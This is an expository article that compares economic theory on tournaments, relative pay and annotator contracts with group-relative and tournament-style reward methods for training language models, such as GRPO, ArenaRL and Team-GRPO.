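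Whitfill and Slocum instead ask evaluators how much they would pay to replace one answer with another. They collected more than 25,000 such judgements from five people, who reported that naming an amount took 6 to 10% longer than choosing a winner. The evaluators didn't have to pay what they named, so the amounts are only stated preferences.

They used the amounts to modify **direct preference optimization** (DPO), a method that trains the policy on comparisons without a separate reward model. In one experiment, evaluators judged answers to three prompts and also said which of two models they preferred overall. Training on the amounts favoured the preferred model in 90% of 401 cases, compared with 83% for ordinary DPO. In a simulation that treated a reward model's scores as the truth, the modified method achieved a 50% higher average reward. But the scores in the simulation had no noise,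 which is the best case for scoring.

Full training on human data gave more modest results. On pairs it had not seen, the modified method favoured the better answer 51.6% of the time, compared with 51.1% for DPO. When Whitfill and Slocum weighted each pair by the amount people would pay, the figures were 56.7% and 52.8%. DPO did better on differences of style, with 66.7% against 55.6%. One would expect this if using the amounts directs training towards the improvements that matter most. On Arena-Hard, a benchmark that compares answers with those of GPT-4, the win rate was 5.9% for the modified method and 3.8% for DPO. Whitfill and Slocum report no margins of error for these results.

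Ordinary grades do not always solve the problem. Whitfill and Slocum show that the scores for all prompts must share a common unit, although adding a constant to all the scores for one prompt leaves the trade-offs unchanged. Scores lack a common unit if an evaluator uses a five-point scale more generously on some subjects than on others. The training algorithm can also remove a common unit. Standard GRPO subtracts each group's mean, which is harmless, but it also divides by the group's standard deviation. Scores of 9, 8, 3 and 2 on one prompt and 5.9, 5.8, 5.3 and 5.2 on another then produce identical advantages, although the differences on the first prompt are ten times as large.

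## Tournaments and contracts in economics

The calculations so far took the quality of the outputs as given and measured how well feedback reveals it. Employers also have to consider how pay affects effort, because workers know how their results will affect their pay when they decide how hard to work. Economists have compared how hard people work in tournaments, which pay by rank, and under contracts, which pay by each worker's own result.

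The employer, whom economists call the **principal**, sees each worker's result but not the effort behind it. A salesperson with a poor month may have made few calls or had bad luck with customers. If employers could see effort, they could pay for it directly and, as Fleckinger, Martimort and Roux (2024) point out in *Should They Compete or Should They Cooperate?*, would have no reason to link one worker's pay to another's.

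Paying for results makes pay depend partly on luck, which costs the employer extra unless workers care only about their average pay and can absorb losses. Most people are risk-averse. Suppose, for example, that the value of money to a worker is its square root. An even chance of $0 or $100 then has an average value of 5, the same as a certain $25, so the employer spends $50 on average to give the worker something worth $25. The employer therefore wants a measure of effort that depends on luck as little as possible.

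### Three ways to pay

Lazear and Rosen (1981), in *Rank-Order Tournaments as Optimum Labor Contracts*, started the modern debate. They compared three schemes:

- a piece rate, under which pay rises in proportion to the worker's result
- a fixed standard, under which the worker gets a high payment for a result above a set level and a low payment otherwise
- a rank-order tournament, in which two workers compete for a large and a small prize.

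If workers are indifferent to risk, all three schemes can produce the efficient amount of effort. In the tournament, the employer does this by setting the gap between the prizes. Suppose two evenly matched workers each have normally distributed luck with a standard deviation of 10 units. Producing one more unit then raises a worker's chance of winning by 1/(2 × 10 × √π), or 2.8 percentage points. With a prize gap of $1,000, the extra unit is worth $28 to the worker, the same as under a piece rate of $28.

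If workers are risk-averse, the best scheme depends on where the luck comes from.

### When rivals' results remove more noise than they add

Suppose a worker's result is the sum of effort, a common shock and private luck. The common shock, such as the state of the regional economy, affects all workers equally and has variance s². Private luck has variance v and is independent from one worker to the next. If pay depends on the worker's own result, the noise in it has variance

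s² + v.

Now let pay depend on the margin between the worker's result and the mean result of the n − 1 rivals. The common shock cancels, but the rivals' private luck enters, with a variance of v/(n − 1) because it averages out over n − 1 people. The total is

v + v/(n − 1) = vn/(n − 1).

Relative pay is therefore less noisy when s² exceeds v/(n − 1). With one rival, the common shock must vary more than private luck, but this threshold falls as rivals are added. If v is 100 and s² is 25, pay based on the worker's own result has a noise variance of 125. Pay based on the margin has a variance of 200 with one rival, 125 with four and 110 with ten. GRPO similarly subtracts the group's mean score as a baseline.

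A true tournament also discards the size of the margin, as any ranking does. For two evenly matched workers with normally distributed luck, the earlier calculation for pairwise comparisons applies, and the result of the contest keeps 2/π, or 64%, of the margin's precision. The result is then as informative about effort as a measurement with noise variance πv, compared with 2v for the margin. A two-person tournament therefore reveals more about effort than a worker's exact result only if s² is above 2.14v. A fixed standard also turns an exact result into a yes or no. If the employer sets the standard at the expected result, the same 36% of precision is lost, so the standard and the tournament are again equally informative when s² = v.

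### Green and Stokey's three results

These calculations use variance as a stand-in for cost and assume particular pay formulas. *A Comparison of Tournaments and Contracts* (Green and Stokey, 1983) compares the best possible tournament with the best possible contract. In its model, a risk-neutral employer hires n identical, risk-averse workers. Each worker's result is the sum of a shock common to all workers and an individual part whose distribution depends on the worker's effort. Workers may get some private information about the shock before they choose their effort, but the employer sees only the results. The contract can set pay as any function of a worker's own result, and the tournament can have any list of n prizes. Both must give workers a minimum expected utility, where utility is the value of their pay to them minus the disutility of their effort.

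**Without a common shock, contracts are better than tournaments.** To prove this, Green and Stokey take any tournament in which all workers choose the same effort and construct a cheaper contract that produces the same effort.

For each possible result, they calculate a worker's chance of finishing in each place if everyone makes the tournament's level of effort. They weight the utilities of the prizes by those chances to get an average, and the contract pays the amount of money that gives this average utility. At any level of effort, a worker therefore expects the same utility from the contract as from the tournament, so the same effort remains the best choice and the job remains just as attractive.

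The contract costs less because of Jensen's inequality. Each extra dollar adds less utility than the one before, so the money needed to provide a given utility is a convex function of that utility. For such a function, the value at the average is below the average of the values. A certain payment therefore costs less than a lottery over prizes that provides the same average utility. A tournament avoids this extra cost only if its prizes are equal, but equal prizes give workers no reason to make an effort.

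Suppose two workers with the square-root utility from before compete for prizes of $100 and $0, which have utilities of 10 and 0. A worker whose result beats 80% of the results a rival might produce has an 80% chance of winning, and so an expected utility of 8. The contract gives this worker the same utility by paying 8² = $64, while the tournament pays $80 on average. Over all possible results, the average payment per worker is $33.33 under the contract and $50 under the tournament.

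The proof fails if there is a common shock, because the same result could then place first in a bad year and last in a good one.

**Tournaments outperform contracts when the common shock varies enough.** The shock moves all results equally, so it never changes anyone's rank, and the best tournament stays as good as before, while contracts get worse. If the shock's standard deviation is ten times that of private luck, extra effort that would have moved an average worker up 20 percentiles in the distribution of results now adds only about 2. The employer can't fully compensate by making pay rise more steeply with results, because the model puts upper and lower limits on the utility that pay can provide. As the shock's variance grows, the best contract eventually becomes a flat wage with no incentive.

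**With enough workers, an employer using a tournament can do nearly as well as one who observes the shock.** In a large group, a worker's rank is a very accurate measure of the private part of their output, which is the output without the shock. A worker whose private part is higher than 80% of the possible values will outrank close to 80% of a thousand rivals. By setting a prize for each rank, the employer can therefore approximate any contract that pays for the private part alone.

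To see how the cost falls in the square-root example, suppose the prizes for n workers range from $0 to $100 and have evenly spaced utilities. For every n, a worker who would beat 80% of possible rival results expects a utility of 8, so the incentives stay the same.

| | 2 workers | 5 workers | 10 workers | 64 workers | Contract, shock observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average pay per worker | $50.00 | $37.50 | $35.19 | $33.60 | $33.33 |

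With two workers, the employer pays 50% more than an employer who can see the shock, but with 64 workers it pays less than 1% more.

Green and Stokey add a practical argument for tournaments. The best set of prizes doesn't depend on how the common shock is distributed, so an employer can design the tournament without knowing how much conditions vary. Ranks may also be easier to determine than exact results. But the theorems assume that workers are identical and that the shock adds the same amount to everyone's result.

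### The informativeness principle

Employers can take rivals' performance into account without basing pay on rank alone. The economist Bengt Holmström showed in 1979 that the best pay scheme uses an additional piece of information only if it reveals something about the worker's effort that the other information does not, a result known as the **informativeness principle**. Using any other information would make a risk-averse worker's pay depend more on luck.

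Rivals' results help measure a worker's effort only because they are evidence about the common shock. The best scheme therefore uses them to estimate the shock and adjusts the worker's own result accordingly, keeping the size of the differences between results. If the shock and private luck are normally distributed, the mean result contains all the information the group provides about the shock.

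How much of the rivals' mean should the employer subtract? Subtracting a fraction b leaves noise with variance

(1 − b)²s² + v + b²v/(n − 1),

which is lowest at b = s²/(s² + v/(n − 1)). With v = 100 and s² = 25, the best fraction is 0.2 for one rival and 0.71 for ten.

| Variance of the noise | One rival | Ten rivals |
|---|---|---|
| Own result only | 125 | 125 |
| Subtract the rivals' mean in full | 200 | 110 |
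| Subtract the best fraction | 120 | 107 |

When a worker is compared with a single rival whose result is mostly private luck, subtracting the rival's full result from the worker's own is worse than subtracting nothing, but subtracting a fifth of it helps slightly. If no common shock affects them both, it is best to subtract nothing.

A model by Fleckinger and colleagues shows how much relative pay can differ from a tournament. Two workers each succeed or fail. They don't mind risk, and the employer can't fine them, so it can motivate them only with a bonus. Suppose effort costs a worker the equivalent of $30 and raises the chance of success from 30% to 60%. Suppose also that, because of shared luck, both workers succeed 46% of the time when both make an effort, rather than the 36% expected with independent luck. The model then gives the following bonuses, each just large enough to make effort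 worthwhile.

| Scheme | Who gets the bonus | Bonus | Average cost per worker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best relative scheme | A worker who succeeds while the other fails | $250 | $35 |
| Individual contract | Any worker who succeeds | $100 | $60 |
| Tournament | The better worker, or the winner of a coin toss after a tie | $200 | $100 |

Being the only worker to succeed is strong evidence of effort, because it happens 14% of the time to a worker who makes an effort and only 2% of the time to one who doesn't. The best relative scheme pays a worker only in this case. The tournament also compares workers, but it costs nearly three times as much because ties are common, and the coin toss that settles them rewards idle workers as often as diligent ones. When workers share luck, it therefore makes sense to use rivals' results, but a tournament is not always a good way to do so.

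The tournament compares better with the individual contract if the employer measures absolute performance badly. Fleckinger and colleagues consider an employer who sometimes mistakes two failures for two successes. Under an individual contract, the employer then pays bonuses for failure. The mistake doesn't affect the tournament, because a coin toss settles both kinds of tie. With the numbers above, however, the tournament is cheaper than the individual contract only if the employer makes this mistake more than 61% of the time.

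### Shocks that change what effort achieves

So far, the common shock has added the same amount to every result. In Nalebuff and Stiglitz's 1983 model, the shock instead multiplies effort, as good weather might increase what a farmer gets from an extra hour of work. Subtracting the rivals' mean no longer removes the shock, because the shock also changes how much each unit of effort adds to the result.

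*Common Shocks and Relative Compensation Schemes* (Magill and Quinzii, 2004) works out how pay should respond to rivals' results when a common shock adds to effort and when it multiplies effort. The key quantity is how fast the logarithm of a result's probability rises with effort. Positive values are evidence of more effort and negative values of less. Suppose private luck is normal with variance 1 and the employer wants an effort of 1. For a result y and a shock η, this quantity is y − 1 − η in the additive case and η(y − η) in the multiplicative case.

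| Evidence of effort | Added shock of 1 | Added shock of 2 | Multiplying shock of 1 | Multiplying shock of 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Result of 6 | 4 | 3 | 5 | 8 |
| Result of 1 | −1 | −2 | 0 | −2 |

When the shock is added to effort, better conditions always make a given result weaker evidence of effort. High results from rivals suggest good conditions, so they should always lower a worker's pay, as in a tournament. When the shock multiplies effort, a high result such as 6 is better evidence of effort in good conditions than in bad ones. A worker with a high result should then earn more if rivals also did well, the opposite of a tournament. A worker with a low result should still earn less if rivals did well. If good conditions instead make effort less useful, the pattern can reverse, so that rivals' success lowers the pay for a high result and reduces the penalty for a low one.

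The additive model is usually applied to executive pay, where it implies that companies should judge their chief executives by performance relative to other firms, to filter out the state of the economy. Magill and Quinzii cite a 1999 survey that found only 20% of large US companies explicitly did so.

### Better measures within a tournament

An employer who has chosen a tournament must still decide what to rank workers by. The informativeness principle doesn't automatically answer this, because, as Holmström himself warned, better information might not help an employer who is restricted to a simple type of contract. Budde (2009), in *Information in tournaments under limited liability*, showed that better information does help in tournaments. He assumed that workers' results were independent, in which case a tournament would not be the best scheme overall.

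Budde's criterion uses the same evidence of effort as the table above. When workers make the intended effort, this evidence averages zero for any measure. One measure is better than another if its evidence values are more spread out around zero, because more of the results then point clearly to high or low effort. In particular, ranking workers by a noisier version of a measure costs more than ranking them by the original.

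If workers don't mind risk and a minimum payment keeps the employer from paying them less, the cheapest tournament gives a single prize to the winner. If luck is normally distributed, doubling its standard deviation doubles the prize needed to motivate the same effort. Expanding the contest from 2 to 16 workers cuts the prize money per worker by 68%, because coming first among 16 is much stronger evidence of effort than beating one rival. If workers are risk-averse, a single prize can expose them to too much luck, and it may be cheaper to reward lower places as well. Larger contests still cost less per worker, since each additional place gives the employer another way to adjust pay.

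Budde also compared the single prize with a scheme used in Japanese firms, in which workers share a fixed bonus in proportion to their results. Unlike a tournament, this scheme seems to keep the size of the differences between results, but when workers don't mind risk, it costs more than giving the whole bonus to the best performer. For these workers it is equivalent to a lottery in which each worker's chance of winning is proportional to their result, so the best performer often loses. Information about the size of the differences therefore helps only if the pay formula uses it well.

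### A test with students

Theories of pay assume that people respond to incentives as the models predict. Wu and Roe (2003) tested this in the laboratory in *Performance and Welfare Effects of Tournament Contracts*. Proposals to ban tournaments in American farming, where some growers objected to being paid according to their neighbours' performance, prompted the study. Earlier experiments had included only luck that affected each participant separately, and Wu and Roe added a common shock that affected all participants at once.

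Four experiments each had 12 students, mostly from Ohio State University. In every round, each student chose a number from 0 to 100, which represented effort. Choosing e cost e²/10,000 dollars, so a choice of 50 cost 25 cents. A student's total was the chosen number plus two random numbers, one shared by everyone and one drawn for that student alone. In the tournament, the student with the higher total in each pair won the larger payment. Under the fixed standard, every student whose total exceeded 41 received the larger payment.

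The two random numbers always had a combined variance of 500, but the share from the common shock differed between experiments. Wu and Roe adjusted the payments so that a student indifferent to risk should choose 37 in every condition and earn about 47 cents per round. After one session of each scheme, the students bid for places in a second pair of sessions, and the bidding removed some of the less motivated students. The table gives averages from the second pair.

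| Common shock's share of the variance | None | 10% | 50% | 70% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number chosen, tournament | 39.7 | 40.1 | 36.6 | 32.1 |
| Number chosen, fixed standard | 36.4 | 43.3 | 40.6 | 39.9 |
| Earnings per round, tournament | $0.41 | $0.41 | $0.46 | $0.49 |
| Earnings per round, fixed standard | $0.49 | $0.50 | $0.47 | $0.45 |

Average effort in the later tournaments was 37.1, almost exactly as predicted, but effort fell as the common shock grew. Wu and Roe suggest that the students were risk-averse and had been working harder to protect themselves against bad luck. With a large common shock, the tournament filtered out most of the luck, so they relaxed. But the students may instead have responded to the smaller gap between the prizes, which Wu and Roe reduced from 55 cents to 32 as the shock's share rose from 10% to 70%, to keep the predicted effort at 37. Each condition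 also had a different group of students, and in the first pair of sessions the tournament always came first.

Students earned more from the tournament only when the common shock made up 70% of the variance. The prizes in each pair always added up to about $1.21, so average earnings could rise only if students chose numbers that cost them less. The higher earnings therefore reflect lower effort and are weak evidence about the value of reduced risk. They do seem to match the theory, in which a two-person tournament removes more luck than it adds once the common shock exceeds 50% of the variance.

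Wu and Roe calculated hypothetical profits for the employer. If profits rose steadily with results, the fixed standard was better in all four conditions. If results above a target added no profit, the tournament was slightly better when the shock's share was 50% or 70%.

### Paying people to compare outputs

The same theory applies to the people who supply preference data for language models. *How Humans Help LLMs* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) analyses how a company should pay an annotator who chooses the better of two outputs. The annotator decides what share q of the labels to make carefully and chooses at random for the rest. The company can't see q, but it can check n labels, for example by showing the annotator some pairs twice and counting how often the two choices agree. A check succeeds with probability (1 + cq)/2, where c, between 0 and 1, measures how well the check detects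 care.

Liu and colleagues compared two simple contracts. A **binary contract** pays a bonus if enough checks succeed, like Lazear and Rosen's fixed standard. A **linear contract** pays in proportion to the share of checks that succeed, like a piece rate. For each, they calculated how far the company's payoff falls short of the ideal, in which it can observe q directly. Apart from constant factors, the shortfall is

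- binary: 1/√(I × n × log n)
- linear: 1/(I × n).

Here, I is the Fisher information one check provides about q. Increasing the number of checks from 100 to 10,000 divides the linear contract's shortfall by 100, but the binary contract's by only 14.

The shortfall is roughly proportional to the variance of the annotator's pay, because a risk-averse annotator demands compensation for luck. Under the linear contract, pay depends on an average of n checks, whose variance falls as 1/n. Under the binary contract, extra care matters only if it might carry the annotator over the threshold, and the range of q in which this is likely narrows to a width of about 1/√n as n grows. An annotator safely above that range gains almost nothing from more care, and so stops adding it while the chance of missing the whole bonus is still of order 1/√(n log n).

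Liu and colleagues also proved that no contract can improve on the linear contract's rate, although another might have a smaller constant. The ranking depends on annotators being able to choose any level of care. If only a few levels were possible, such as careful and careless, a threshold could distinguish them almost perfectly. Earlier work by Frick and colleagues shows that the binary contract's shortfall would in that case shrink exponentially with n. If annotators didn't mind risk, a linear contract would reach the ideal with any number of checks.

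The company can use fewer checks if each one is better. The information from one check is I = c²/(1 − c²q²). At q = 0.8, this is 2.5 for c = 0.98 and 0.3 for c = 0.5, so under a linear contract the company needs about eight times as many of the weaker checks. Comparing labels with an expert's can be a weak check when the choice is a matter of taste, because a careful annotator may still disagree with the expert. Asking the same person twice avoids this problem, but the model assumes that careless labels are random. An annotator who always picks the longer output without reading either would match their own earlier choices every time and collect the full payment.

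## Tournament rewards among a model's own outputs

A policy in training writes a group of outputs, and the algorithm makes each one more or less likely according to its reward. The policy does not decide how hard to work, as an annotator does, but two parts of the economic theory still apply. A hard prompt or a strict judge is a common shock because it lowers every score in the group, as a recession lowers every salesperson's results. Luck in the rewards is also still a drawback, even though a model is not averse to risk, because noisier updates need more outputs to reach the same precision.

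### What the group mean already removes

Suppose a stricter judge takes one point off each of the four scores from the first example, so that 9, 8, 3 and 2 become 8, 7, 2 and 1. The group's mean falls from 5.5 to 4.5, and the advantages remain

+3.5, +2.5, −2.5 and −3.5.

Subtracting the group-mean baseline removes the shift but keeps the margins. Ranking removes both, since it gives 4, 3, 2, 1 regardless of the shift or the margins.

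The earlier condition for relative pay also applies to the baseline if all outputs have gradients of similar length. Let s² be the variance of average scores between prompts and v the variance of scores within a prompt. Subtracting the mean score of the other K − 1 outputs gives less noise than subtracting the same number for every prompt if s² exceeds v/(K − 1). For example, if half the prompts have a pass rate of 0.9 and half have a pass rate of 0.1, s² is 0.16 and v is 0.09. Subtracting a fixed baseline of ½ then leaves scores with a variance of 0.25, while subtracting the mean of the other outputs leaves a variance of 0.18 in groups of two and 0.10 in groups of eight.

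Green and Stokey's case for tournaments compared them with contracts that pay each worker only on their own result. GRPO with graded feedback scores each output relative to the others in its group, so it already has the tournament's main advantage, and it also keeps the margins between outputs.

Ranking resists some errors that subtracting the mean doesn't remove. If a strict judge halves every score, the advantages also halve, but the order stays the same. Dividing by the standard deviation would correct this too. A judge that scores outputs in separate calls may also be strict with one and lenient with another, and subtracting the mean can't cancel errors that differ between outputs. The best case for a tournament in training is therefore that the judge compares outputs more reliably than it scores them.

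### Replacing a win with the chance of winning

A single match is a noisy reward, because an average output may win against a weak opponent. Suppose the policy independently samples two outputs for the same prompt, and the second serves as the first's opponent. Let W be 1 if the first output wins and 0 if it loses, and let w be its chance of winning, averaged over possible opponents and any errors by the judge. The trainer can use either W or w as the reward.

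The average update is the same. Once the output is fixed, so is ∇ log π, and averaging W over opponents gives w. But the variance differs. For any one parameter, the law of total variance gives

variance using W = variance using w + average of w(1 − w) × (∇ log π)².

The last term can't be negative, so using the chance of winning never adds noise and usually removes some. This derivation parallels Green and Stokey's first proof, which replaced a lottery over prizes with a guaranteed payment. The saving in their proof came from workers' dislike of risk, whereas in training it comes from needing fewer outputs.

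In the toy policy that writes A, B, C or D with equal probability, the chances of winning are 0.875, 0.625, 0.375 and 0.125, if a coin toss decides matches between two copies of the same output. With a baseline of ½, both rewards give an average push of 0.094 on A's adjustable number. The variance of the push from one sampled output depends on how many independent opponents it meets:

| Reward for one output | Variance of the push on A's number |
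|---|---|
| Result against 1 opponent | 0.038 |
| Average result against 3 opponents | 0.022 |
| Average result against 7 opponents | 0.017 |
| Exact chance of winning | 0.014 |

With the exact chance of winning, the trainer therefore needs 36% as many outputs as it does with single matches. In a real group, the outputs are each other's opponents, so the pushes aren't independent because they share opponents. Averaging over more opponents still gives a result closer to w.

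With a judge that never errs, an output's win rate w is only its percentile among everything the policy might write, so even unlimited opponents would not reveal the margins by which it wins or loses.

### Tournament formats and their cost

Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *ArenaRL*, tried five ways of ranking a group:

- In a **round robin**, every output meets every other, and the reward depends on the share of matches it wins.
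- With an **anchor**, each output meets only one reference output, which the policy writes by choosing its most probable token at every step.
- In a **seeded knockout**, matches against the anchor give a provisional order. The outputs then play a knockout arranged so that the best seeds don't meet early.
- In **double elimination**, an output drops out after two defeats.
- In the **Swiss system**, outputs with equal records meet for a fixed number of rounds.

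They tested the formats on travel planning with groups of eight. The last column of the table below gives the share of matches the trained model won against answers from strong commercial models, excluding ties. Before this training, the model won 16.4%. The table also includes two formats from other systems.

| Format | Comparisons, 8 outputs | Comparisons, 16 outputs | Matches won after training, % |
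|---|---|---|---|
| Anchor | 7 | 15 | 27.8 |
| Unseeded knockout | 7 | 15 | – |
| Swiss system | 12 | 32 | 28.3 |
| Double elimination | 14 | 30 | 30.2 |
| Seeded knockout | 14 | 30 | 32.5 |
| Three moving anchors | 18 | 42 | – |
| Round robin | 28 | 120 | 32.9 |

The seeded knockout did almost as well as the round robin with half the comparisons, and this saving grows with the size of the group. Comparing each output only with the anchor takes few comparisons, but it gives little information about the order of two outputs that both beat the anchor or both lose to it.

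The results of an unseeded knockout depend heavily on the draw. If an infallible judge compares outputs A, B, C and D, ordered from best to worst, B meets A in the first round a third of the time and finishes with no wins, like D. *Tournament-GRPO* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) therefore repeats the knockout with new draws and adds up the wins. This reduces the effect of luck, but the scores still differ from those of a round robin. Over many repeats, the four outputs average 2, 0.67, 0.33 and 0 wins per knockout. Rescaled to run from 0 to 1, these become 1, 0.33, 0.17 and 0, while the round robin gives 1, 0.67, 0.33 and 0. After subtracting the mean, B's advantage is +0.17 in the round robin and −0.04 in the repeated knockout. The knockout favours the winner so strongly that it partly resembles picking the best output.

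The three moving anchors come from *Reasoning Arena* (Zhou, Yang and colleagues, 2026). Outputs finish at different times, so the system compares each new one with the best, worst and median of those that have already arrived. Some outputs therefore meet stronger opponents than others, which makes the share of matches won misleading. Fitting the Bradley–Terry model corrects for this. Suppose one output wins a third of its matches against opponents of strength +1, and another wins two-thirds against opponents of strength −1. Their estimated strengths are 1 + ln ½ = 0.31 and −1 + ln 2 = −0.31, so the output that won the smaller share gets the higher estimate. Zhou and colleagues also add a penalty that pulls the estimates towards zero, because a few matches can otherwise produce extreme values.

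All three systems then rescale the results to a fixed range within each group. In *ArenaRL*, the best output gets 1, the worst gets 0, and the rest are evenly spaced between them. After division by the standard deviation, a group of four always has advantages of +1.34, +0.45, −0.45 and −1.34. This holds even if the four outputs are equally good and the judge's order is random. Because ranks give every group the same spread, they don't avoid the problem Zhang and colleagues raise with GRPO, that it magnifies noise when scores are close together.

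### Whether relative scoring explains the gains

All three systems beat the trainers' own baselines, often by a lot. Relative scoring could explain the gains, but so could more judge calls, better material for the judge, or a different choice of training prompts.

The possible explanations are hardest to separate in *ArenaRL*. With groups of 16, its travel model won 41.8% of its matches, while GRPO with individually scored answers won 16.4%, no more than before training. On long research questions, the figures were 64.3% and 25.2%. Both methods used the same judge model and marking criteria, but the judge was given only the final answer for GRPO, and also the reasoning and tool use, such as web searches, for *ArenaRL*. *ArenaRL* also judged each pair twice, once in each order, to cancel any preference for the first or second position, so it needed about 60 judge calls per group of 16, compared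 with 16 for individual scores.

Another weakness of the research result is that the percentages count only questions on which the model finished an answer. *ArenaRL*'s model finished 99 of the 100 test questions and GRPO's finished 17, so GRPO's 25.2% is based on only 17 answers. Finishing far more often is a real improvement, but it could be due as much to the information the judge received as to how it reported its verdict.

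In *ArenaRL*, increasing the group size during training from two to 16 raised the travel model's win rate from 20.8% to 41.8%. This is consistent with the argument that more opponents reduce noise, but a larger group also gives the policy more chances to find a good plan.

Yang and colleagues made a closer comparison. They trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model to write research reports, with eight outputs per prompt. Every method used the same judge and marking criteria, and only the way they turned judgements into rewards differed. The single-score method gave each output one overall mark. Other methods used a separate call to mark each output on each of five to seven criteria, or 40 to 56 calls per prompt. One of these, GDPO, normalizes different rewards separately before combining them. The table gives scores on Deep Research Bench, where the untrained model scored 32.1.

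| Reward | Judge calls per prompt | After one pass through the data | After two passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| One overall score, GRPO | 8 | 38.6 | 32.1 |
| Separate criteria, GRPO | 40–56 | 42.8 | 41.2 |
| Separate criteria, GDPO | 40–56 | 40.6 | 50.7 |
| Round robin | 28 | 46.3 | 50.6 |
| Knockout, once | 7 | 42.4 | 50.2 |
| Knockout, 2 repeats | 14 | 51.0 | 53.0 |
| Knockout, 3 repeats | 21 | 52.3 | 47.8 |
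| Knockout, 4 repeats | 28 | 46.3 | 55.0 |
| Knockout, 8 repeats | 56 | 47.0 | 53.8 |

After one pass, the round robin outperformed every method that scores outputs separately. After two passes, GDPO, one of those methods, had caught up, so relative scoring was not necessary for a good result. Yang and colleagues report a gain of 4.5 points over the strongest baseline, based on comparing their best setting with the round robin. The gain over GDPO is 4.4 points.

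Each figure comes from a single training run, and results seem to vary a lot between runs. Going from three repeats to four lowered the score by 6 points after one pass and raised it by 7 after two, although more repeats should reduce noise in the rewards and so should not lower the score. The best result was also selected from ten settings, five of which used a different format in which the judge picks two winners from each set of four. The ten settings averaged 51.8 after two passes, only about 1 point more than GDPO or the round robin.

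Scores from a second judge, a model that played no part in training, are better evidence. On the reports from the first pass, the runs in this two-winner format with one to four repeats scored between 38.6 and 43.1, compared with 35.5 for the round robin and 33.5 for GDPO. The advantage therefore doesn't come only from learning what the training judge scores highly. Under both judges, the runs with two and four repeats scored higher than those with one and three, so more repeats didn't reliably help here either.

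The number of judge calls is also a poor predictor of training time. Training with a single knockout took 60 hours, compared with 11 for individual scores, even though the knockout used one fewer call per prompt. Each comparison requires the judge to read at least two long reports, and each round can't start until the previous one finishes. Training with the round robin took 89 hours.

*Reasoning Arena* comes closest to isolating relative scoring. It uses mathematics problems with known answers, so an automatic checker can mark the outputs. When all eight outputs for a problem pass or all eight fail, GRPO gets no training signal from them. Zhou and colleagues used a judge model to compare the reasoning in those groups only, and used the checker for the rest. They trained an 8-billion-parameter Mistral model and averaged its results over six tests of mathematics, science and programming.

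| Reward | Groups judged | Judge calls per judged group | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checker only | None | 0 | 46.3 |
| Individual scores | All | 8 | 47.3 |
| Round robin | All | 28 | 51.6 |
| Checker, then individual scores | 47% | 8 | 51.3 |
| Checker, then round robin | 45% | 28 | 53.5 |
| Checker, then three moving anchors | 43% | 18 | 53.9 |

Having a judge score the groups that the checker couldn't separate produced 5.0 points of the 7.6-point gain. Switching from individual scores to a tournament added another 2.2 to 2.6 points. That is a fair first estimate of the value of relative scoring, but the tournaments made 2 to 3.5 times as many judge calls in those groups. The individual scores also seem to have had only three levels, 0, 0.5 and 1, so many outputs must have tied. Using a finer scale or averaging several scores per output might have closed part of the gap.

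Adding the judge calls also made training steps faster, because the model had to generate fewer outputs. The checker-only method discards groups whose outputs all get the same result and generates new ones until it has a full batch, which took an average of 908 outputs per training step. With the moving anchors, 455 were enough, and each step took 27% less time.

### When one output changes another's reward

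Trainers who want variety may give an output a bonus for differing from the rest of its group. The output's reward then depends on the policy's other outputs, which undermines the usual justification for the group-mean baseline. In *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament*, Gao, Shi and colleagues (2026) work out what GRPO optimizes instead.

Write "own" for the reward an output can expect, and "others" for the total its K − 1 groupmates can expect when that output is in the group. GRPO without division by the standard deviation follows, on average, the direction

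average of (own + α × others) × ∇ log π, with **α = −1/(K − 1)**.

The gradient of the group's average reward has α = +1, because raising a groupmate's reward also raises the average. A baseline that doesn't depend on the group gives α = 0. GRPO's α is negative, so an output gains when its groupmates' rewards fall.

Apart from a constant factor, an output's advantage in GRPO is its own reward minus the average of the other K − 1 outputs' rewards. With ordinary rewards, a groupmate's reward doesn't depend on this output, so its product with the output's ∇ log π averages to zero, as with any valid baseline. If the output does affect a groupmate's reward, the product no longer averages to zero and stays in the update with its baseline weight, −1/(K − 1).

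In a group of two, outputs A and B that score 9 and 8 have advantages of +0.5 and −0.5. If both receive a bonus of 2 for differing from each other, their rewards rise to 11 and 10, but their advantages stay the same because the baseline removes the bonus as it would any common shock. GRPO therefore can't learn from this kind of bonus when K = 2, however large the bonus is.

In larger groups, an output's own reward includes the bonus for a pair once, and the baseline cancels part of it, leaving a weight of (K − 2)/(K − 1) for a group of K outputs. The group's gradient counts the bonus twice, once for each member of the pair. GRPO therefore keeps a third of the correct weight with four outputs, three-sevenths with eight, and always less than half. The trainer can compensate by multiplying the bonus by 3 for four outputs or by 7/3 for eight, but no multiplier works for two. Multipliers also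 generally fail when the reward is quality multiplied by difference, a form in current use, because the two outputs of a pair then earn different bonuses.

Gao and colleagues tested the theory on GlobalOpinionQA, a set of survey questions with people's answers from many countries. A 9-billion-parameter Qwen model had to answer as a randomly chosen adult from a given country, so that its answers would match the country's distribution. The reward for an answer was twice the share of people in that country who gave it, minus the share of the other outputs in its group that matched it. The error was the squared distance between the model's distribution and the human one on questions not used in training, and it was 0.20 for the untrained model.

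| Error after training | 2 outputs | 4 outputs | 8 outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 0.49 | 0.18 | 0.18 |
| Baseline independent of the group | 0.13 | same average update | same average update |
| Team-GRPO | 0.08 | 0.07 | 0.08 |

With two outputs, GRPO made the model more than twice as inaccurate as before. If both outputs give the same answer, both lose the same amount, so the penalty for repetition cancels. Only the reward for popular answers remains, so the model learns to give the most popular one every time. For a question that people answer 60% "yes" and 40% "no", the theory predicts 100% "yes" with two outputs, 80% with four and 73% with eight. As the group grows, the prediction approaches 70% but never reaches 60%. A baseline independent of the group also leads to 70%.

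Gao and colleagues propose a correction, **Team-GRPO**, that gives each output K times the amount by which its presence changes the group's average reward. An output that adds variety then gets credit for the bonuses it brings to other outputs. For rewards based on pairs, this needs no further judge calls because the trainer already has the necessary numbers. In a group of two, removing one output leaves nothing to compare, so the method estimates a baseline from the remaining output and other prompts. The updates are somewhat noisier than GRPO's, with up to about twice the variance for groups of four or more in exact calculations.

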